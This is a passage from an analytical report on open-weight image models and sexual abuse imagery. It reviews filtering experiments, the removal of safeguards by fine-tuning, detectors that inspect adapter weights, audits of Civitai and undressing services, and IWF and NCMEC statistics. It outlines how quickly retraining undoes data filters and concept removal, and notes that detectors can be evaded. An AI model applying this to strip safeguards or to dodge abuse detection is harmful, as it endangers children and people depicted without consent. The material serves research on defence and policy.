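*Patronus* (2025) applies a similar idea to a second component, the decoder, which turns the model's internal numbers into a visible picture. The decoder is meant to output unsafe content as a blank image, even after malicious retraining.

### Filtering the training data under controlled conditions

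Comparing Stable Diffusion 1 with version 2 could not isolate the effect of filtering, because too much else changed. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) isolated it by training their own models from scratch. They used two collections of web pictures, of 2.3 million and 34.3 million, and trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on each, keeping everything else the same. They filtered out pictures of children and used a child wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in for abuse imagery.

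The first difficulty was filtering out the pictures of children. The best of more than 20 automatic methods found 94% of these pictures in the smaller collection, leaving about 9,800, and wrongly flagged 35% of the pictures without children. In the larger collection, the same method found 87% and left about 519,000.

The experimenters then requested the forbidden combination and had people judge the results. They reported the smallest number of attempts, n, that gives a 95% chance of at least one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability r, that chance is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. For the filtered models, n was 12 with the smaller collection and 9 with the larger, so roughly 22% and 28% of single attempts succeeded. Only a closed service could detect that a user was making repeated attempts.

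After fine-tuning with the smaller collection, the filtered model needed one more attempt than the unfiltered one, and with the larger collection it needed no more. The fine-tuning took 16 minutes on one professional graphics card. Filtering made no significant difference for depicting a particular child, although only five people judged those pictures.

Raters put the average age of the children at about 15 in pictures from the filtered models, compared with seven or eight for the unfiltered ones. Fine-tuning brought it back down to 10 or 11. Filtering also affected innocent requests, making mothers look older and leaving one model with trouble drawing playgrounds.

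A better filter would have left fewer images of children in the training data, so Creţu and colleagues also tested a concept the model could not have seen. They chose a Pokémon character that first appeared in November 2022, after Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained. No prompt produced the character before fine-tuning, but afterward 87 of 100 pictures showed it wearing glasses. A cartoon animal may be easier to teach a model than a realistic human body, but the result makes it hard to argue that perfect filtering would have withstood fine-tuning.

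They conclude that current child filtering offers "limited protection to closed-weight models and no protection to open-weight models". They propose that filtering should count as successful if adapting an open-weight model to the forbidden use takes about as much effort as training one from scratch. Training the first Stable Diffusion took tens of thousands of hours of graphics-card time, while undoing their filter took 16 minutes.

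This does not directly test Stable Diffusion 2, whose makers removed adult content but kept images of children. The models were also much smaller than commercial ones. Creţu and colleagues expect larger models to be easier to misuse, because a filter misses more unwanted images in a larger collection, but they did not train a larger model. Kamachee and colleagues still maintain that filtering out sexual content makes misuse substantially harder. The two positions are compatible if filtering mostly stops people who would never fine-tune a model.

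### What a step count means for real users

Even taken at face value, 2,500 steps is not much training. In *Evaluation without Generation*, Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) collected the training records of adult-content adapters on Civitai made for Stable Diffusion XL. The median adapter was trained for 1,776 steps, and a quarter were trained for 4,000 or more. Some hobbyists therefore already train for longer than GIFT's longest test, even with no defence to overcome. The adapters were also trained on more pictures, with a median of 590. Creţu and colleagues' 16-minute run was also longer than 2,500 steps.

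If a future defence made it take a hundred times longer to remove the safeguard by retraining, sixteen minutes would become about 27 hours on one graphics card. That would be a nuisance for a hobbyist and would defeat many people with no experience. But most users never need to retrain the model, because one skilled person can do it and upload the variant for everyone else to download. The effort that matters is that of the most capable person willing to share, and a step count averaged over ordinary users is a poor measure of it.

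Kamachee and colleagues argue that friction helps because a large share of the people who make non-consensual imagery are teenagers. This is a good argument for making finished tools harder to find but a weaker one for tamper resistance, because a teenager who opens an undressing app relies on work the app's operator has already done.

Tamper resistance could still delay misuse. Somebody has to remove the safeguards from each new base model, and if that took weeks of expert effort, fewer people would do it and fewer variants would exist for others to download. An offender who works alone and avoids sharing sites would also have to remove them himself. No published defence for image models has been shown to require that much effort to remove.

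Premise 1, that people could easily remove the safeguards, looks right for image models. Users can leave out the filters, ordinary concept removal loses most of its effect within a few hundred training steps, and a data filter was undone with 16 minutes of training. The question remains partly open only for GIFT, because nobody has published the point at which it fails on explicit content.

### Checking a variant without generating a picture

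If one shared variant is enough, the place to intervene is where people share it. Sharing sites can read an uploader's description, but descriptions are unreliable. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, examined 63,288 image adapters on a large platform and found detailed training records for only 21%. Because US law bans generating abuse imagery, sites cannot test a suspect model by prompting it for some. Civitai has built concept removal into its own web generator, where users cannot retrain the model. But according to Suriyakumar and colleagues, Civitai still relies on reports from users and outsiders to find harmful uploads.

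Suriyakumar and colleagues, at MIT, Boston University and Thorn, developed a way to test adapters without generating images. They attach an adapter to its base model and feed in random noise with no text description. They record the activity of the model's inner layers as it processes the noise, and stop before a picture forms. Averaging many runs gives a profile of what the adapter changes, and a simple classifier learns to tell the profiles apart. They call the method Gaussian probing, after the statistical distribution of the noise.

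The researchers first trained 1,000 adapters on harmless pictures and 1,000 on adult ones to check that the method worked. Then they tried it on adapters that offenders had made. Authorised organisations held those adapters throughout, and the researchers never possessed abuse imagery. For comparison, they took about 1,000 harmless and adult adapters from Civitai. The last column of the table, calculated from the sample sizes, gives the highest miss rate consistent, at 95% confidence, with missing none.

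| Base model | Abuse adapters tested | Missed | Harmless adapters wrongly flagged | Miss rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 0 | Under 1% | 15% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 34 | 0 | Under 1% | 8% |
| FLUX.1-dev (2024) | 74 | 0 | 4.21% | 4% |

A press release, WebWire's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, describes this as 100 percent accuracy. That is true of the abuse adapters but leaves out the false alarms, which matter a great deal at the scale of a sharing site. If 100,000 adapters were uploaded for FLUX and 100 of them were abuse adapters, the test would catch all 100 but also flag about 4,200 harmless ones, so only one flag in 43 would be right. More computing might lower the error rate, since the researchers could use only four noise samples per adapter for FLUX, compared with 512 for the other two models.

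Some adult adapters were also flagged as abuse material. Suriyakumar and colleagues point out that these flags may be correct, because the adapters' makers could have trained them partly on abuse imagery.

The researchers present their results as evidence that the groups can be separated in this data, but they do not claim near-perfect detection in practice. They obtained the abuse adapters differently from the Civitai ones, so differences in how people made the two sets may have helped the classifier. The test is designed to find only adapters trained directly on abuse material, and the researchers acknowledge that it would miss other ways of gaining the same ability. The test still works against one simple disguise that badly weakened a cruder method.

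Africa and colleagues go further and fingerprint an adapter without running the model. An adapter adds a grid of numbers to certain layers of the base model. In the simplest case, that grid combines a cue, which determines when the adapter acts, with a direction, which the adapter adds to the layer's output. Standard linear algebra recovers the direction, which stays the same when the adapter is made stronger or weaker. The fingerprint consists of the directions from all the layers, joined end to end.

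They tested this on 957 harmless adapters, 300 of which they had trained on synthetic faces of adults, youths or children. The fingerprint separated the three age groups with a score of 0.993, where 1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is guessing. On 627 adapters for unrelated subjects such as birds and textures, the age classifier made no confident false identifications. It scored 0.96 for children on adapters built to hide their subject. Gaussian probing scored slightly lower on age but slightly higher across all seven subject categories. Combining the two methods worked better than using either alone.

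But this classifier detects children rather than abuse, so it could also flag a parent's adapter for family portraits. Nobody has tried the method on an adapter that combines children with sexual content. Africa and colleagues also found two moderately effective ways to evade the classifier, and withheld the details.

In *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models*, Budd and colleagues (2026) propose combining several checks of this kind, including inspection of a model's weights and of the path it takes from noise towards a picture. An offender would have to fool all of them at once. The design's accuracy has not yet been measured, and they recommend controlled experiments as the next step.

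A site that adopts any of these tests will still have to decide how to handle flagged uploads. In the United States it cannot lawfully generate a picture to check a flag, so its moderators would have to judge from the score, the description and whatever else they know about the uploader.

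## Audits of model-sharing sites and undressing services

Experiments show that one person could undo an image model's safeguards in minutes. Premise 2 is about how many people did so, or relied on someone who had. Researchers cannot see what happens on private computers, so they count what is public: variants on sharing sites, visits to undressing services and, in one 2026 study, finished pictures on a forum. All these numbers are large, but only the pictures are themselves abuse. Someone may download a variant and never use it, or visit a service without making an image.

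### Variants that depict real people

Every upload on a sharing site comes with metadata: a title, a description, tags that the uploader chose, a date and a download count. Will Hawkins and two colleagues at the University of Oxford based *Deepfakes on Demand* on this metadata and, for ethical reasons, never ran any of the variants. (Hawkins also worked at the time for Google DeepMind, whose parent company sells a closed image generator.)

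The researchers began with Civitai, where uploaders can tag a variant as depicting a celebrity. They found that nearly all the tagged variants were for making photorealistic pictures of an identifiable person. By the end of 2024 there were 34,439 of them, and people had downloaded them 14,908,183 times since the site opened in November 2022. Four in five were LoRA adapters.

"Celebrity" is a loose term here. More than 1,000 of the variants also had an Instagram tag, and one person depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers there. Some uploaders needed only about 20 photographs to train an adapter, and many private people have posted that many online.

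The finding that 96% of such variants depict women comes from a smaller sample. Hawkins and colleagues collected 15,349 variants from Civitai and Hugging Face whose names mentioned Stable Diffusion or Flux, an open-weight image model that Black Forest Labs released in August 2024. They left out variants with few downloads and read the names and descriptions of the rest to decide which depicted a real person. About 2,080 did, nine-tenths of them on Civitai. In the larger set, 97 of the 100 most downloaded variants depicted individual women, which is consistent with the 96% finding.

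Of the 34,439 variants, 14.5% had a tag that suggested sexual content and fewer than 0.5% had an explicit one. Civitai's rules at the time probably explain part of why so few variants were labelled as sexual. They banned sexual images of real people from the site's pages but not the variants that could make them, so uploaders could comply by advertising with clothed pictures. Civitai banned likenesses of real people altogether in 2025. Some descriptions did mention explicit training pictures. The share of variants made for sexual use is therefore unknown. That share is also of limited importance, because people can combine an adapter for a face with a variant that generates nudity, whatever the adapter's maker intended.

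Download counts are just as hard to convert into a number of victims. One person may download ten variants and use none of them, and some people use a celebrity's likeness for jokes or film posters. But someone can make thousands of images with a single downloaded variant and share the file without the site's operators knowing. Hawkins and colleagues add that the same variant may appear on both sites, and that they could not count variants trained at home or shared in private groups.

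The audit found that the variants came from 2,804 accounts. One account had uploaded 975 of them, and about half had uploaded only one. The accounts received roughly $1,500 in tips altogether, so few uploaders can have been motivated by tips. Downloads were spread more evenly than uploads. The hundred most popular variants accounted for less than a tenth of all downloads, and the rest averaged about 390 each. Removing only the most popular variants would therefore have left most of this activity in place.

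The supply also grew quickly. Monthly uploads of new variants jumped in August 2024, when Flux came out, and totalled almost 2,400 in December. By then, 44% of the new Flux adapters on Civitai depicted real people. In the hand-labelled sample, Flux likenesses had about 722,000 downloads on Civitai after a few months, nearly as many as the 759,000 for Stable Diffusion likenesses. The comparison is rough, because the sample includes only variants whose names mention the base model. Still, it suggests that uploaders need only a few months to adapt a better base model to the same use, so having to start again with each new model may not slow them down much.

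### Sexual content across Civitai

*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025; published in *Big Data & Society* in 2026) covers the whole of Civitai over two years, using the metadata of 40,630,560 images and 231,252 models. Civitai rates each image on a five-level scale loosely based on film ratings. The share it rated unsuitable for work rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024.

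The 80% may include images that are not pornographic. In their breakdown of the ratings by gender, Wagner and Cetinic count everything above the mildest level, which is for pictures safe for all ages. If the 80% uses the same rule, it includes pictures that a film for teenagers could show. Civitai assigns the ratings with a mixture of software and human review, and such software wrongly flags pictures of women more often than pictures of men. Much of the site is also devoted to cartoons, with about a third of the models tagged as anime, the Japanese animation style. Sexual drawings of invented adults do not depict a real victim.

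*Civiverse* (2024), an earlier study of Civitai, had also found sexual content growing faster than other content. It noted that closed services such as DALL-E and Adobe Firefly have strict rules on such material, which may skew the results. People who want sexual images have fewer services to choose from, so the rise on Civitai may reflect restrictions elsewhere as well as demand for these images.

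Wagner and Cetinic identified likenesses of real people with a different label from the one the Oxford researchers used, a "person of interest" flag in the site's data. They found 33,804 flagged adapters, about 15% of all adapters on the site. The two studies' totals are within 2% of each other, which suggests that neither label is wildly unreliable. But both studies used the same site's records at about the same time, so both would miss any file whose purpose the uploader had disguised.

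Wagner and Cetinic then tried to identify these people by extracting names from the file titles and asking three language models who each person was. They kept an answer only if at least two models agreed on the name and country and all three agreed on the gender. After merging variants of the same person, they had 8,243 individuals. The total of more than 33,000 adapters therefore includes many of the same person, with up to four per person on average. Actors were the most common group, and adult performers came second among the women. The method can recognise only people with a public record, so this step excludes private individuals.

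Besides examining the labels, they gave each of the ten most downloaded standalone models, most of them modified versions of Stable Diffusion, a one-word prompt for a picture of a woman and another for a picture of a man. Although the prompts didn't ask for nudity, the women were mostly nude, while the men often wore professional clothes. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and XL had a weaker form of the same bias.

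Adapter files sometimes contain the captions that their makers trained them on, which can reveal more than the public description. Among the most downloaded models with readable captions, about half included at least one sexual term, and 5.6% included terms that usually refer to sexualised depictions of minors. However, makers often caption their pictures with automatic software, and the most common kind takes its vocabulary from an anime site full of explicit terms, so a caption may reflect the software's vocabulary as well as the maker's purpose.

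Hawkins and colleagues found no variant made for photorealistic images of children, which Civitai prohibits. The site reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for AI CSAM and removing five to ten a month. Offenders share such models in more closed settings, so an audit of a public site is nearly useless for measuring AI CSAM.

### Undressing services

Installing a model and choosing adapters for it takes patience and a good graphics card. The operator of an undressing service chooses and adapts a model, runs it on rented or owned servers, and offers it through a web page or chat bot. Customers only have to upload a photograph and pick an option.

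*Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues, 2024) examined what 20 such sites advertised, without testing any of them. Nineteen specialised in images of women. Some offered to put the person in a sexual position as well as remove her clothes. Five sold access to their model so that other people could open their own sites, which means a new operator may not need technical skill either. The researchers wrote in an article for USENIX, a computing association, that some sites paid commissions of up to 50% to anyone who brought in customers.

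Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, made the first well-known measurement of this market. According to Kamachee and colleagues, it found that 34 providers had more than 24 million unique visitors in September 2023. Spam links to such services on platforms including Reddit and X had increased by more than 2,000% since the start of that year. Graphika concluded that a custom trade on niche forums had become an automated online business.

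The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London think tank, has made two later counts. *The Ecosystem of Nonconsensual Intimate Deepfake Tools Online* covered May 2025. *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) was much broader and had funding from the UK AI Security Institute.

| Period | Sites | Traffic per month | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 34 providers | More than 24 million unique visitors | Providers of synthetic NCII |
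| May 2025 | 31 sites | Almost 21 million visits | Sites hosting tools for synthetic intimate images |
| December 2025 to March 2026 | 181 sites | 40.1 million unique visitors | Undressing sites, plus face-swapping, image-editing and video tools open to the same misuse |

The increase from 24 million to 40 million in the table should not be read as growth, because the latest count includes general editing tools that articles and forums recommended for undressing people. Many visitors to those tools presumably wanted something else. Adding up each site's unique visitors also counts a person three times if they visit three sites. The average per site fell from about 700,000 to about 220,000, as one would expect from a longer list that includes many small sites.

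Visits allow a slightly better comparison, if the institute defined a visit the same way in both studies. The 31 sites had almost 21 million visits in May 2025, while the ten largest sites in the later study had 161 million over three months, or about 54 million a month. That looks like real growth, but the ten largest sites may include tools that the earlier study would have left out.

Counts of visits and visitors don't measure how many images are made. Sites usually offer one to five free images, then sell credits that cost between $0.10 and $0.50 per image. Many people leave when they have to pay, and others make dozens of images. The counts also leave out services that run entirely inside messaging apps.

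The latest study shows that these services are easy to reach. Of the 181 sites, 163 were accessible from the UK on 1 April 2026, and only two of those checked that users were adults. About half the visits to the ten largest sites came directly, without a search or a link, and a quarter came from search engines. Social media accounted for under 4%, mostly from mainstream platforms such as YouTube and X. Many of the 181 sites belong to connected operators who share hosting and branding, so there are fewer businesses than sites.

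### Which models the services run

Premise 2 depends on how many of these services run on open-weight models, and there appears to be no published count. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue writes that undressing tools "typically" build on open models such as Stable Diffusion or Flux, but gives no figure. Kamachee and colleagues show the same link in their supply-chain diagram. Ding and colleagues describe undressing apps as simple interfaces to generative models, and list both open-weight and closed models that can make such images.

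Most services probably use open weights. An operator who relied on a closed service would have to get past its filters for every customer and could lose the account at any time. No model owner can cut off an operator who runs downloaded weights, and the sharing sites offer ready-made variants. The timing also fits, since the surge Graphika measured came in the year after Stable Diffusion's release.

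Undressing apps are older than Stable Diffusion. One had more than 95,000 active users in 2019, according to Ding and colleagues. They also cite reports of people using closed chatbots to alter photographs of women to show them in bikinis. Some services sell other sites access to their model, so twenty sites might depend on one operator's choice. Better marketing and easier payment could also have contributed to the 2023 surge.

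A researcher could try to identify the model behind each service by uploading a consenting adult's photograph and running detection software on the result. But such software does worst on this kind of picture. An undressing service changes only part of a real photograph, so a detector tends to classify the whole picture as real. Police seizures, court cases or leaked records may be the only way to get a reliable answer. Until then, the 40 million monthly visitors help show how widespread this abuse is, but nobody can say what share of them use services built on open models.

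### Finished pictures on a forum

Pictures made from scratch are easier to trace. For *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected 80,366 posts made between 27 January and 8 March 2026 on an anonymous forum where people upload an ordinary photograph of someone and ask other users to make a sexual image. Software picked out the AI-made sexual images, and the researchers counted all the videos as abuse after finding that a sample of 200 was almost entirely AI-made sexual content. This left 24,105 items: 13,539 fully synthetic images, 2,363 undressed photographs and 8,203 videos.

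They then used a commercial detector to find the likely source of each fully synthetic image and each video. It attributed 42.4% of the images to the Stable Diffusion family and 15.3% to Flux, and 66.5% of the videos to Alibaba's Wan and 7.3% to HunyuanVideo. Together these four open families account for about 64% of the items it examined. The detector chooses the most likely candidate from a list, so it may attribute an item to the wrong model. The researchers left out the undressed photographs because the detector is unreliable on them. Even with a sizeable error rate, open models would account for thousands of abusive items on one forum in six weeks.

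Audits of sharing sites also miss the abuse of private people, which is common on the forum. About 56% of the items there depicted people who were not celebrities, whereas earlier studies had put the figure at 4.7%. The software that identified celebrities was right on 88% of a test set, so the true figure could be somewhat under half, but hardly as low as 4.7%. The forum invites requests for pictures of anyone, so private victims are more common there than on a site where makers choose what to publish.

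Training a likeness adapter takes a set of photographs, which are plentiful for celebrities. Newer methods can work from a single picture, so an abuser who targets a classmate or colleague has no reason to train an adapter, let alone publish one. The count of 34,439 variants on Civitai therefore provides almost no information about private victims, and a fall in that count would not prove that fewer people were being harmed.

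Cui and colleagues also followed the links that users posted and collected 1,451 model variants that their publishers described as sexual. Nearly all were on an archive that keeps copies of models removed elsewhere, and 63% had disappeared from their original site at least once. An audit of Civitai or Hugging Face alone would have missed these variants.

This evidence supports part of premise 2 more firmly than the rest. People modified open image models in very large numbers, and abusers used open models to make sexual images of real people at scale. It is less clear how often they had to remove a working safeguard to do so. Stable Diffusion 1 had hardly any safeguards in its weights, and a likeness adapter teaches a model a face without removing any. The forum's videos fit the premise better, because Alibaba reported filtering Wan's training data. But the strength of that filter is unknown,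 so the videos do not show whether users overcame a serious obstacle.

Probably only a few people did the technical work. Cui and colleagues found that a small core of active makers sustained the forum, and the most prolific posted 780 items. People who requested images needed only a photograph, so a safeguard would have reduced this abuse mainly by stopping those core makers.

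## Hotline counts, police cases and surveys

An audit of a public sharing site finds almost no AI CSAM, because offenders exchange it elsewhere. Hotline analysts and the police do see it, and surveys can reach children who never reported what happened to them. Newspapers and ministers often quote these sources, but headlines misreport what several of the best-known figures mean. Almost none of the figures separate images made with open-weight models from images made with closed services.

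### The Internet Watch Foundation's counts

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is one of the few hotlines allowed to search for abuse imagery itself as well as act on tips from the public. It began monitoring AI-made material in early 2023. Its first report, in October 2023, included a study of pictures on one forum on the dark web, which people reach with software that hides their identity. The pictures analysts saw that year mostly showed a single child, posed stiffly. In a July 2024 update, they described the first fully synthetic videos, which flickered and were easy to tell from real footage. Of the AI images they assessed on a forum in 2024, they judged 90% realistic enough for UK law to treat as photographs.

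The annual totals are separate from these forum studies and count the reports analysts logged in their ordinary work. A report usually covers one web page, which can hold one picture or hundreds. The table counts only realistic material, not cartoons or other drawings, which UK law treats separately.

| Period | Reports | Still images | Videos | All items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 42 | not given | not given | not given |
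| 2024 | 193 | 7,050 | 13 | 7,063 |
| 2025 | 491 | 4,586 | 3,443 | 8,029 |
| January to June 2026 | not given | 6,310 | not given | not given |

The foundation announced the 2025 total in March 2026, in the IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026), as a 14% rise on the year before. That percentage is enough to work out roughly what happened to still images:

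8,029 ÷ 1.14 ≈ 7,040 items in 2024

Only 13 of those were videos, so about 7,030 were stills. In 2025, 3,443 of the 8,029 were videos, which leaves 4,586 stills. The foundation's count of still images fell by about a third in a year it described as a record.

The Internet Watch Foundation's own records show that all of the 2025 increase came from video. Its *AI-generated child sexual abuse* reports 7,063 realistic items for 2024, which makes the fall in stills 35%. (A later two-year total implies 7,007, but the difference is too small to matter.)

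Still images then rose again. The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* gives 6,310 for the first half of 2026, which is 38% more than in all of 2025 (the press rounded this to 40%) but 10% fewer than in all of 2024. A reader who saw only the 2026 headlines would not know that the count had fallen in 2025.

### How searching affects the count

Offenders probably did not make a third fewer still images in 2025 and then increase their output again in 2026. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* says that the totals depend partly on where analysts look and what the public reports. IWF analysts also had the impression that offenders were moving from stills to video as open video models became available, though the foundation does not record this. If they were, the offenders' output or the analysts' attention changed, and probably both did.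 The rebound in 2026 suggests that any move to video was not lasting, but the half-year announcement covered only stills, so outsiders cannot check what happened to video.

The effect of searching is easier to see in the reports column. Reports rose by 154% in 2025, while items rose by 14%, so the average report contained about 16 items, down from about 37 in 2024. The item count therefore depends heavily on whether analysts happen upon a few very large collections. A single page with 500 pictures would have added 11% to the 2025 count of stills.

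The size of the increase also depends on the period chosen. In July 2025, The Japan Times' *AI-generated child abuse webpages surge 400%, alarming watchdog* (2025) reported 210 web pages with AI material in the first half of the year, up 400% from 42 in the same months of 2024. By the end of the year, the increase in reports was 154%. Rises of 14%, 154%, 400% and, for videos alone, 26,385% are all correct readings of the foundation's figures for 2025.

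The increase in videos is too large for more searching to explain. Analysts had written about synthetic videos in July 2024, so they already knew to look for them. They found 13 that year and 3,443 in 2025. Even if they had searched ten times as hard the second year, a 26-fold increase would remain unexplained.

All these counts may also be too low, and the shortfall may be growing. The foundation records an item as AI-generated only if its source or its metadata (the information stored with a file) indicates this, and offenders can remove the metadata. As models improve, analysts will log more synthetic images as photographs, so a better model could reduce the count of AI images. According to the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, known AI images were about 1% of the 449,298 criminal images the foundation recorded in 2025. The true share is probably higher, but nobody knows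 by how much.

Severity has changed too. UK law sorts CSAM into three categories, from A, the most severe (which includes rape and sadism), to C (which includes sexualised posing). In 2025 analysts placed 65% of AI videos in Category A, compared with 43% of other criminal videos, and 23% of AI stills, compared with 15% of other stills. Metro's *AI-kinderporno wordt een steeds groter probleem* (2026), a Dutch news report, states that the images were becoming more severe in the first half of 2026. But by its own figures, the share of stills in Category C rose from 62% to 88%, with 350 images in Category A and 403 in B.

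About 1,050 of the 2025 stills (23%) were in Category A, the most severe, or about 525 per half-year. In 2026, analysts therefore found Category A stills at a lower rate, while finding stills overall at nearly three times the 2025 rate. Undressing services, which make nude pictures, could produce that pattern, as could a few large collections of posed images.

### The basis for calling open models the preferred tool

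The foundation calls open models the "tool of choice" for offenders who make AI CSAM because they run on the user's own computer, accept any request and have no moderator. It bases this claim on posts analysts read on offender forums, including members' warnings to each other against online services, rather than on a count of images by model.

The models shared on the forums are better evidence than members' opinions. On one forum that analysts examined in December 2025, users could download 202 models, including some trained to depict known victims of abuse. High-profile threads for sharing models attracted tens of thousands of views. An adapter doesn't work without the weights of the base model it modifies, so people who trade adapters must be using open weights. This evidence agrees with what Thorn has reported from observing offenders.

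The forum evidence describes a particular group of offenders. People join such a forum to exchange files and techniques, so most of those who post there will be able to run a model at home. Someone who uploads a neighbour's photograph to an undressing service doesn't need a forum, so analysts who study forums won't see his case. The finding that open models are preferred may therefore be true of committed, technically minded offenders but not of everyone who makes AI CSAM.

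The foundation's descriptions suggest two groups of this kind. It warns that apps can now generate abusive imagery with minimal effort, but an analyst writing about 2025 describes images whose makers used powerful hardware and methods that can take months to master. Analysts also found AI companion sites where users could generate criminal images while chatting with simulated child characters. People had reached some of these sites through advertisements on mainstream social media. The foundation does not say which models the sites ran.

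### The CyberTipline's 1.5 million reports

The United States has a much larger reporting system. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit, has run the CyberTipline since 1998, and federal law requires American companies to report any suspected CSAM they become aware of on their services. In January 2023, NCMEC began tracking reports connected with generative AI. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives 4,700 such reports for 2023, 67,000 for 2024 and 1.5 million for 2025.

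Some accounts put the 2025 figure at over 400,000 because they leave out the 1.1 million reports, of the 1.5 million total, that Amazon's AI division sent. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops*, published at the end of March 2026, breaks down the remaining reports.

| What the 2025 reports concerned | Number |
|---|---|
| Amazon: suspected CSAM in data for training AI | 1.1 million |
| Other companies: CSAM in training data | Over 12,000 |
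| Users generating or possessing AI CSAM | Over 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate it from an uploaded file and a written request | Over 30,000 |
| Users altering or otherwise using AI on a CSAM file, with no written request | Over 145,000 |
| Other uses, such as sexual chat | Over 3,000 |
| Some link to AI, but too little information to say what | Over 133,000 |

The rows add up to about 1.43 million. NCMEC does not explain the gap between that and the total, though some of it is presumably rounding. At least 1.11 million reports, roughly three-quarters of the total, were about material found in training data. These reports concern old abuse imagery, or files that software mistook for it, and do not show that anyone generated a new picture. About 7,000 reports, or half of one percent, were about users generating or possessing AI CSAM, the category closest to what the total is popularly taken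 to mean.

The confusion arose because companies tick the "Generative AI" box on the report form for very different reasons. In mid-2025 *The New York Times* reported 485,000 AI-related reports for the first half of the year, under a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet. Of those, 380,000 came from Amazon. According to Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Bloomberg reporters discovered the following January that Amazon had been scanning its training data for matches with known CSAM, and Amazon said that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, had interviewed NCMEC and technology companies about the form a year earlier but had not guessed this explanation.

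Many of Amazon's matches were not CSAM. According to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026), Amazon had set its scanner to flag too much rather than too little, which produced "a high percentage of false positives". NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that the reports contained neither the files nor the codes that would have identified them, so its staff could not check the matches.

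Without Amazon, AI-related reports still rose sixfold, from at most 67,000 in 2024 to about 400,000, according to the full-year breakdown that NCMEC published two months after Pfefferkorn's letter. Her conclusion that there had never been a massive increase in reports of AI CSAM therefore goes too far. The increase may have been larger still, because Amazon's AI division sent 30,759 reports in 2024. If those also came from scans of training data and NCMEC counted them as AI-related, excluding them lowers the 2024 figure to about 36,000 and makes the increase elevenfold.

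It is less clear what the 400,000 reports describe. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* combines three of the rows above into a total of over 182,000 reports involving offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" AI CSAM. Four-fifths of these are from one row, which NCMEC elsewhere describes as users who "engage or alter" a CSAM file with AI. That description might cover someone who uploads an existing abuse picture to a chatbot, even if no new picture results. A report of an attempt can also mean that a safeguard worked, because the company noticed the request and may have refused it.

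NCMEC's staff also look at the files, which gives a firmer number. Between January 2023 and December 2025 they classified more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated. The companies that submitted the files had marked just over 11,000 as AI-generated, although the form had offered that option since October 2023. The staff's figure is the best American count of AI CSAM itself, but it too misses any AI-generated file that the staff took for a photograph.

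### What the CyberTipline cannot see

More than 99% of CyberTipline reports come from companies, and five companies sent over three-quarters of the 2025 total. A company can report only what passes through its own systems. When someone runs an open-weight model at home, no company sees the request. The picture can enter the CyberTipline only if they later upload it or send it through a service that checks for abuse imagery.

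The rows about users who generate or alter imagery, or attempt to, therefore mostly describe people who used somebody else's server. Some of those servers may run open-weight models behind a web page, but NCMEC does not publish that detail. The 182,000 reports do not establish what open-weight models have done, nor do they show that closed services cause most of the harm, because closed services are where the reporting happens.

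*A Core Demographic of People Who Love AI* (Tangermann, 2026), an article about offenders' use of open-weight models, wrongly gives 1.5 million as the number of "instances of AI-generated CSAM" reported in 2025. Most of the 1.5 million reports came from one company checking its own training data, which child-protection groups have asked developers to do.

### Police cases

When police seize a suspect's computer, they can examine the model files and software on it, and often the pictures made with them. Their records could therefore provide information that hotline counts cannot. Little of this information is public, and there appears to be no published tally of cases by model.

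The best-known police operation is Operation Cumberland, in which Europol, the European Union's police agency, supported authorities from 19 countries in February 2025. It targeted a group that distributed fully AI-generated CSAM, and police identified 273 suspects and arrested 25. The foundation's account of the operation includes Europol's complaint that some countries had no law against such material, but doesn't identify the model that produced it. The number of suspects is a poor measure of how many people can use these tools, since members of a distribution network can obtain images without making any.

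Journalists have learned somewhat more by asking investigators directly. For an investigation published in October 2026, Bloomberg spoke to more than a dozen specialists in child protection and law enforcement. According to F-NEWS's German summary, *Pädophile nutzen Open-Source-KI für Missbrauchsbilder von Kindern*, Bloomberg describes freely available models turning up in criminal investigations. Many investigations begin with a report from an online company, so police should be more likely to catch people who use online services than people who work entirely offline. Finding open models in these cases anyway gives some support to the foundation's view, but without the total number of cases, we can't tell whether they are the usual tool.

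According to Tangermann, Rebecca Portnoff, a child-safety specialist at Thorn, also told Bloomberg that more than 500 open models were in use for making CSAM, up from fewer than a dozen two years earlier. This suggests that the supply of such models has grown a great deal. The count does not measure how many images anyone made, and some of the increase could come from hobbyists splitting the same work among many small variants. It is also not independent of other evidence in the debate, because Portnoff co-wrote the paper by Kale and colleagues and works for Thorn, whose observations of offenders other researchers rely on.

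*Abuse at scale*, by the organised-crime research institute GI-TOC, says that researchers and law enforcement agencies have repeatedly shown that people can bypass the protections on commercial platforms. It says open models are an even greater challenge because offenders can build undressing and "de-aging" tools from them. This is a reasonable expert judgment about what offenders can do with each kind of model, but it isn't evidence of what they did in actual cases.

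Synthetic images can also weaken cases that do not involve AI. Defendants in some countries may claim that genuine evidence of abuse is a fake that shows no real person, which lawyers call the "deepfake defence". The foundation says such arguments have been limited so far.

### Surveys of children

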